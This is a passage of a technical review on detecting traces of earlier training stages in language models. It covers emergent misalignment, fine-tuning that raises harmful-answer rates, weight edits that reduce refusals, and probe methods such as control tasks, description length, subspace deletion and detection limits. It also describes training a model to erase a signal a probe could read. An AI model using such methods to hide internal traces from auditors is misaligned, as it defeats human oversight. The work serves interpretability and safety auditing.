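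| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Movement along v penalised | Movement along random directions penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0 | 19.0 | 8.5 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0 | 17.5 | 6.0 | 15.6 |

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty lowered the cosine from 0.648 to −0.211 and prevented 70% of the rise in harmful answers. The model learned its task equally well, with a loss of 1.384 compared with 1.392. This result is much stronger evidence than the cosine alone because it shows that changing the movement along v changes the answers.

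Most of the percentages come from only two runs, so they are imprecise. On a larger set of 500 requests, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised harmful answers from 2.8% to 12.1%, compared with 4.0% to 19.0% on the smaller set. Poppi and Lukas also tried rewarding movement along v, which gave 59% harmful answers in the largest model. But only one of those runs finished, and the paper reports two incompatible values for its task loss, 1.392 and 11.762.

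The random directions are a weak control because the drift projects about 40 times as far onto v as onto a typical random direction. With the same λ, the squared penalty would be about 1,700 times smaller for the random direction and would hardly restrict training. Poppi and Lukas added calibrated random directions in a later set of runs. Another useful control would penalise movement along a different direction that safety training had changed. Without it, the result may show only that preserving a model's reaction to harmful prompts keeps it safe.

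### Edits that stay in the weights

Weights can preserve an earlier change even when behaviour doesn't. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, a study from an ICLR 2026 workshop, builds a change directly into the weights and then trains the model further. One common way to remove a unit direction u permanently is to alter every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

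W′ = W − u(uᵀW)

After this edit, the matrix's output no longer has any component along u. This is useful for studying traces because researchers know the exact location and size of the earlier change, which they never do with ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers used steering vectors to edit the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, making them refuse less often or answer more briefly. They then trained the models further with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. The new behaviour weakened only when the training data contradicted it. Even where the behaviour had largely reverted, further training removed less than 2% of the steering vector from the weights in every condition. The researchers suggest that the models developed other pathways that reduce the effect of the edit.

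The low recovery is not very surprising, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, and reversing a particular edit is just one of many ways to restore a behaviour. The same figure may not apply to a change the model learned through training, since further training might reverse that more easily. But the result does show that a model can return to normal behaviour while the change in its weights remains almost intact.

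*Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes a similar claim about safety training that precedes reasoning training. The researchers pruned neurons related to reasoning, saw a sharp drop in harmful responses, and concluded that the later training had masked the safety mechanism without deleting it. For this to be convincing, pruning the same number of other neurons should have no such effect, and the pruned model should still answer ordinary questions well, since damage can make a model less harmful just by making it less capable.

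Rao and colleagues measured how sharply the path of the added LoRA weights turned during training by comparing each checkpoint with those five steps before and after it. The cosine between the two differences is −1 for a straight path and +1 for a complete reversal. The path turned suddenly around step 200 of the first round of risky advice, but not in later rounds, and the turn did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. Later rounds showed larger oscillations, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

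Rao and colleagues interpret this as evidence against stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. Their result applies only to how the weights moved, because they did not probe activations. An activation direction such as the toxic persona direction could still have followed the behaviour closely.

### Where the measures disagree

None of the main studies compares a corrected model with a skipped-stage model that had the same later training:

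| Study | Earlier stage, then later stage | Measured after the later stage | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code, then secure code or health advice | Behaviour | Original model |
| *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* | Harmful data, then aligned data | Behaviour | Same model before correction |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code, then benign conversations | Behaviour | Original model |
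| Rao and colleagues | Risky advice, then safe advice, and the reverse | Behaviour and weights | Other phases of the same run |
| Poppi and Lukas | Safety training, then harmless data | Activations and behaviour | Random directions |
| *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* | Weight edit, then ordinary fine-tuning | Weights and behaviour | The edit itself |

Only the small Qwen experiment made that comparison, and it found no excess misbehaviour from the harmful stage. The main studies therefore don't provide enough data to compute the remaining share of an effect, as defined earlier for projections. They do show that the usual counts of misaligned answers can recover within a few dozen steps while something else about the model does not. This agrees with the lag that Luo and colleagues observed between a model's outputs and its internal representations, and with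 the training-order signal that persisted through 30 epochs of mixed training.

The most direct conflict is between the findings on weights and those on activations. The embedded edit stayed almost complete in the weights, but Poppi and Lukas found that activations began moving back at the first step. Both can be true of the same model, because a new pathway that cancels an old change makes the late activation look normal even if the old change is still in place.

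Another result from Poppi and Lukas shows that weight changes and activation shifts are only loosely connected. Fine-tuning on general instructions and fine-tuning on code changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions (cosine 0.08), but shifted activations on harmful prompts in similar directions at layer 31 (cosine 0.79). If a late-layer projection has returned to the level of a model that skipped the earlier stage, an investigator should therefore also check the layers nearer to where that stage made its change, since the trace may still be measurable there.

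## What a successful probe does not prove

If a probe sorts towns by training stage with 90% accuracy, some linear function of the activations predicts the label on that test set. In published work, researchers usually also conclude that training put the information there or that the model uses it. Either conclusion can be wrong. It can also be wrong to conclude that a stage left no trace because a probe scored at chance.

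### Probes that learn the task themselves

With enough weights and labelled examples, a probe can learn a labelling that the model doesn't represent. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this with a control task, which keeps the inputs and possible labels of the real task but gives each word a fixed random label. Nothing in the language model corresponds to these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

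Suppose a test set has 100 questions, 80 of them about towns that also appear in the probe's training data. The control task assigns each town a random label, A or B, which is the same in every question about that town. A probe that has memorised the training towns gets those 80 right and half of the other 20 by guessing, so its control accuracy is 90%. If it scores 93% on the real labels, its selectivity is only 3 points, and the 93% is hardly evidence about training stages. If the investigator splits the data by town, so that every test question is about a new town, control accuracy falls to about 50% and the control task mainly serves to check that the split worked.

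Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point in accuracy but lost most of its selectivity. Considering selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 0.6 points less accurate than one on the first layer but 5.4 points more selective, possibly because it is easier to identify the word from the first layer.

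There are good objections to using selectivity as a general measure of probe quality. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the control doesn't resemble a natural task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper gave the opposite result. A control task is therefore more useful for checking whether a particular probe could have memorised its answers than for ranking probes.

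Researchers can also design a control task to test for one suspected shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. If towns from A tended to have longer names, a developer could likewise shuffle the labels among towns with names of equal length.

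### Counting the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the simpler of their two versions, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block:

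L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in block | activations, probe trained on earlier blocks)

K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and the sum runs over the later blocks. The code is shorter when the probe needs fewer examples to predict the labels well.

Suppose each of 800 towns has one of two labels, and the labels are sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. Without a probe, this takes 800 bits. With one set of activations, a probe compresses the last three blocks to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits per label, so the total is 100 + 50 + 60 + 80 = 290 bits. With another set, the rates are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the total is 410 bits. Both probes predict the last block equally well, but the second needed more examples to do so.

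Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a nonlinear probe, using the other version of code length, which counts the size of the probe directly. In ELMo's first layer, the probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, and the codes took 85 and 470 kilobits respectively. In the embedding layer below, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer (267 kilobits against 163). Across ten probe settings at that layer, the random tags had higher accuracy in eight but never had a shorter code.

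Code length could help to compare a finished model with a skipped-stage model when both probes have nearly the maximum score, but it doesn't identify what a probe has learned. If every question from A contained the same unusual word, the code would be very short because the probe could rely on that word alone.

### Surface cues in the text

The usual check for such a cue is to train a classifier on the text alone, for example on word counts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to predict which capabilities a query requires and includes 220 queries with misleading wording. Probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 79.1% on the misleading queries, while classifiers based on word counts, short word sequences and sentence embeddings all scored about 62%.

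A probe can beat a text-only classifier on average even when the text alone is enough to predict some of the labels. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports that probes for types of reasoning step beat text-only classifiers overall in three models. But the text-only classifier did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, because these steps use stock phrases. A study of several training stages should therefore report the text-only baseline for each pair of stages.

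A probe that beats a word-count classifier may still rely on a subtler cue, but Reblitz-Richardson's moral probe also transferred to types of sentence with different cue words. The hardest type used nearly the same words for moral and immoral acts, so the words alone gave only 57% accuracy. A probe trained on the other three types still reached 81% on it. Average transfer accuracy across the four types rose from 55% before the model had any training to about 82% by step 9,000, so the model must have learned most of what the probe detected.

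The text baseline is the same for every model that reads the same prompts, so a cue in the text can't by itself explain why a probe works better on the finished model than on the skipped-stage model. But training can make a cue easier to read from the activations. For example, training on flattering answers might lead a model to represent the politeness of a question more clearly, and a probe for stage A could then be detecting politeness.

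### A null for texts that merely differ

A probe can outperform a shuffled-label baseline just because the two groups of texts differ in some irrelevant way, as they nearly always do. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) built a null baseline to account for such differences when testing whether activations distinguish memorised texts from others.

For each of several texts, such as the MIT software licence, they collected the original, which the model could recite (M), a paraphrase it could not recite (C), and a further paraphrase (D). They put 24 neutral phrases in front of each to create variants. They then trained a probe to separate M from C on all texts but one, tested it on the text left out, and did the same for C and D. The effect of memorisation is the difference between the two accuracies at a layer:

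g = accuracy(M against C) − accuracy(C against D)

With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed near 50%. But probes separated paraphrases C and D with about 70% accuracy in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 80% in those of Mistral-7B, although neither model had memorised either paraphrase. An investigator who used only the shuffled-label baseline would have counted those 20 to 30 points above chance as memorisation. With them subtracted, the average gap over layers was still 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.30 in Mistral-7B and 0.35 in Pythia-70M.

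The subtraction doesn't remove everything unrelated to training. In a run with seven texts, the average gap in Pythia-70M was 0.323, but a copy with random weights, which had memorised nothing, still had a gap of 0.188. The originals may differ from the first paraphrases more consistently than the two paraphrases differ from each other. The paraphrased MIT licence, for example, denies the permission that the original grants. How the gap changes across layers is better evidence of a training effect. In the random network it was largest in the first layer and about zero in the last, while in the trained model it peaked at 0.643 in layer four. Rupa and Andy also ran a larger test, with 30 texts they had found in the training data and controls built by a fixed procedure. The gap in that test peaked at 0.413.

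The small number of texts matters more than the number of variants. In GPT-2 Medium, resampling the neutral phrases gave an interval of 0.184 to 0.203 for the gap, but leaving out one text at a time gave gaps from 0.095 to 0.250.

The same subtraction works for training stages. If stage A's questions differ in style from stage B's, the developer can write a third set that differs from B's about as much, mix it into stage B, and train a probe to separate it from B's original questions. Both sets come from the same stage, so the probe's accuracy shows how much style alone contributes.

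### Deleting one direction

Even a trace that comes from training may have no influence on what the model does. Investigators often test for influence by deleting a direction from the activations while the model runs, as in the work on emergent misalignment. For a probe, the direction is its weight vector w, scaled to length one, and each activation h is replaced by h′ = h − (h·w)w. If performance drops, they conclude that the model used the information; otherwise, they conclude that it did not use it. When Rupa and Andy did this at layer four of Pythia-70M, the gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the memorised texts, and their log-probability fell by at most 0.116 nats per token.

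Jiang argues in *Refit the Probe* that deleting a probe's direction usually doesn't remove the information, so the model's performance afterward doesn't show whether it needs that information. Suppose a model stores a binary label y twice, so that its activation is h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry, so that its direction is w = (1, 0). Deleting w leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a refitted probe recovers y perfectly from the second entry. The model fails at its task if its later layers read the first entry and is unaffected if they read the second, even though y is still available in both cases.

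Jiang tested this on small networks trained to track bracket depth or parity (whether the number of ones is odd). In 58 of 60 trained networks, probes refitted after the deletion stayed within two points of their original accuracy. In a transformer trained on brackets, accuracy was 100% before and after the deletion, and in a Mamba model trained on parity it went from 98.7% to 98.8%. In Rupa and Andy's experiment, the memorisation signature had partly returned by layer six, so the continued recitation is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signature.

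### Deleting a whole subspace

In iterative nullspace projection, the investigator fits a linear probe, deletes its direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting all these directions from the running model then tests whether the model still works without the information a linear probe could read. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions.

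They applied it to the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 entries per activation, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction before | After deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
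| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

In experiments by Elazar and colleagues, probes could identify where a phrase starts with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet deleting this information did not harm the model's word prediction. They suggest that the model may use the information in an earlier layer. Deleting information about grammatical relations nearly destroyed word prediction, but so did deleting 738 random directions, which is almost the whole activation, so the damage alone doesn't show that the model relied on grammatical relations. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with the damage from deletion, although six data points can't establish much.

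Jiang used the same method to re-examine results from single-direction deletion. The pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M had learned the parity task through fine-tuning. Deleting one direction had lowered Pythia's accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. Deleting 256 directions found by successive probes removed 0.71 and 0.89 of the two models' above-chance accuracy, while deleting 256 random directions removed less than 0.03. For example, if chance is 50%, a fall from 98% to 64% is a loss of 34/48, or 0.71.

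Most of the deletions in the two pretrained models were incomplete, since probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. On the bracket task, deleting random directions alone lowered Pythia's score by 0.42. Deletion also removes only what a linear probe can read. In one small Mamba run, probes fell to chance after 23 deletions and the model still solved the task well, perhaps because it read the quantity nonlinearly. The experiments also used small state-tracking tasks that the networks had just learned, not traces of earlier fine-tuning. A network is much more likely to depend on a quantity it has to report than on a trace of earlier training that no longer affects its score.

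In the running example, the developer could test whether the model uses the trace by deleting the subspace that separates A's towns from B's and counting flattering answers, then repeating the count with random subspaces of the same size deleted instead. Predictions about the model's behaviour need this kind of evidence, but many audits don't. An auditor who only wants to know whether stage A took place can rely on a trace that the model doesn't use, provided the trace doesn't appear without stage A.

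### When a probe finds nothing

A linear probe can score at chance even when the label is easy to compute from the activations. Suppose towns in group A have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and towns in group B have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so logistic regression assigns zero weight to both entries and performs at chance, but the product of the entries is always 1 for A and −1 for B. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a real example in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

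A probe that reads only one token position can also miss a trace. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M to remove the difference between memorised and control texts along the probe's direction at the last token. A new probe on activations averaged over all tokens still reached 91% to 96% accuracy in the middle layers. When they also trained the model to remove the difference in that average, a linear probe's accuracy dropped to 55% at layer three, but the best nonlinear classifier still reached 79%. Developers may one day train against probes like this, so an auditor should vary both the token position and the type of classifier.

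Accuracy far below chance does not prove that a signal remains. At the last layer of the model trained against the last-token probe, a new probe had 0% accuracy on held-out texts. Rupa and Andy conclude that training had reversed the signal rather than removed it, and they recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. But leaving out one text at a time can give this result without any consistent signal. Suppose three pairs of texts differ by 2, −1 and −1 along some direction, so that the average difference is zero. When the first pair is left out, the other two average −1, and when either of the others is left out, the remaining two average 0.5. Each time, the average has the opposite sign to the pair left out, so the probe gets that pair wrong. Training that pushes the average difference towards zero could create this situation.

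The corrected accuracy also needs its own null distribution, because it can never fall below 50%. Rupa and Andy took the highest corrected accuracy over five layers. With shuffled labels, that maximum was at least 92.9% in about one run in 20.

### Planting a trace of known strength

A negative result means little until the investigator knows how large a trace must be for the test to detect it. The developer can measure this by planting a trace. They randomly split the third set of invented towns, which no model trained on, into two halves and shift the activations of one half by ε standard deviations along some direction. They then run the whole procedure as usual, including the choice of layer. The detection limit is the smallest ε that the test detects in, say, 80% of repetitions.

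A calculation gives a rough idea of the answer. Assume that activations have d independent entries with equal variance, and that the probe is a difference of means fitted to n towns, half from each group. Its accuracy is then about

Φ(½ ε² / √(ε² + 4d/n))

With unlimited training data, the probe's accuracy becomes Φ(ε/2), the best possible, where ε is the size of the trace in standard deviations. With 400 test towns, a probe needs a true accuracy of about 56% to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level. A probe that uses the right direction reaches that accuracy at ε = 0.31. A probe fitted to activations with 2,048 entries from 1,600 training towns reaches it only at ε = 0.87, where the best possible classifier would be 67% accurate. So an investigator who finds nothing with the fitted probe can't exclude a trace of half a standard deviation.

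Real activations have correlated entries, so planting an effect is better than relying on the formula. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions that leaked into training data, planted effects of different sizes in two simulations. The test detected an effect of size 1.5 in 86% of cases in one simulation and 78% in the other, and an effect of size 3 every time, but it often missed effects smaller than about 1. The detection rate fell from 82.5% to 45% when the researchers split their reference texts by a variable only loosely related to the real surface difference, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 5% or below.

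In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), the researchers added a known signal to measurements from 148 checkpoints and found that their test became reliable only when the signal was about 7.7 times as large as the one actually present. Their negative result therefore does not rule out sizable effects below that limit. They also note that the limit applies only to the kind of signal they added. A limit measured by adding a shift along one direction, for example, would not show how well the test detects a nonlinear trace.

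It is best to estimate the smallest detectable effect before running the main experiment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* simulated its main statistic with and without a planted effect before measuring any model, and checked that the statistic grew with the size of the effect. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) advises against running an experiment if no feasible sample size could detect the expected effect. It also recommends stating the detection limit in the sentence that reports the result, as in "no trace above 0.9 standard deviations".

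Adding an artificial shift to saved activations tests the probe, but not the choice of prompts. To test the prompts as well, the developer can train models on 1%, 10% and 100% of dataset A and find the smallest fraction that the test detects, first right after training on A and again after training on B.

### Judging a published claim

| Claim | Least evidence it needs | Commonest missing control |
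|---|---|---|
| Activations reveal which stage an item came from | Accuracy on new items above both a text-only classifier and the same probe on a model without that training order | Text-only classifier |
| A stage shifted the model's activations | A difference from skipped-stage models that exceeds the variation between training runs | An equally long irrelevant stage |
| A behaviour's direction is still raised after correction | A higher projection than in the skipped-stage model, along a direction computed from other data | Skipped-stage model |
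| The model uses the trace | A change in answers after deleting the trace, with a refitted probe at chance and random subspaces of equal size for comparison | Refitted probe |
| The stage left nothing | Chance accuracy at several layers and positions, with linear and nonlinear probes | Planted trace and detection limit |
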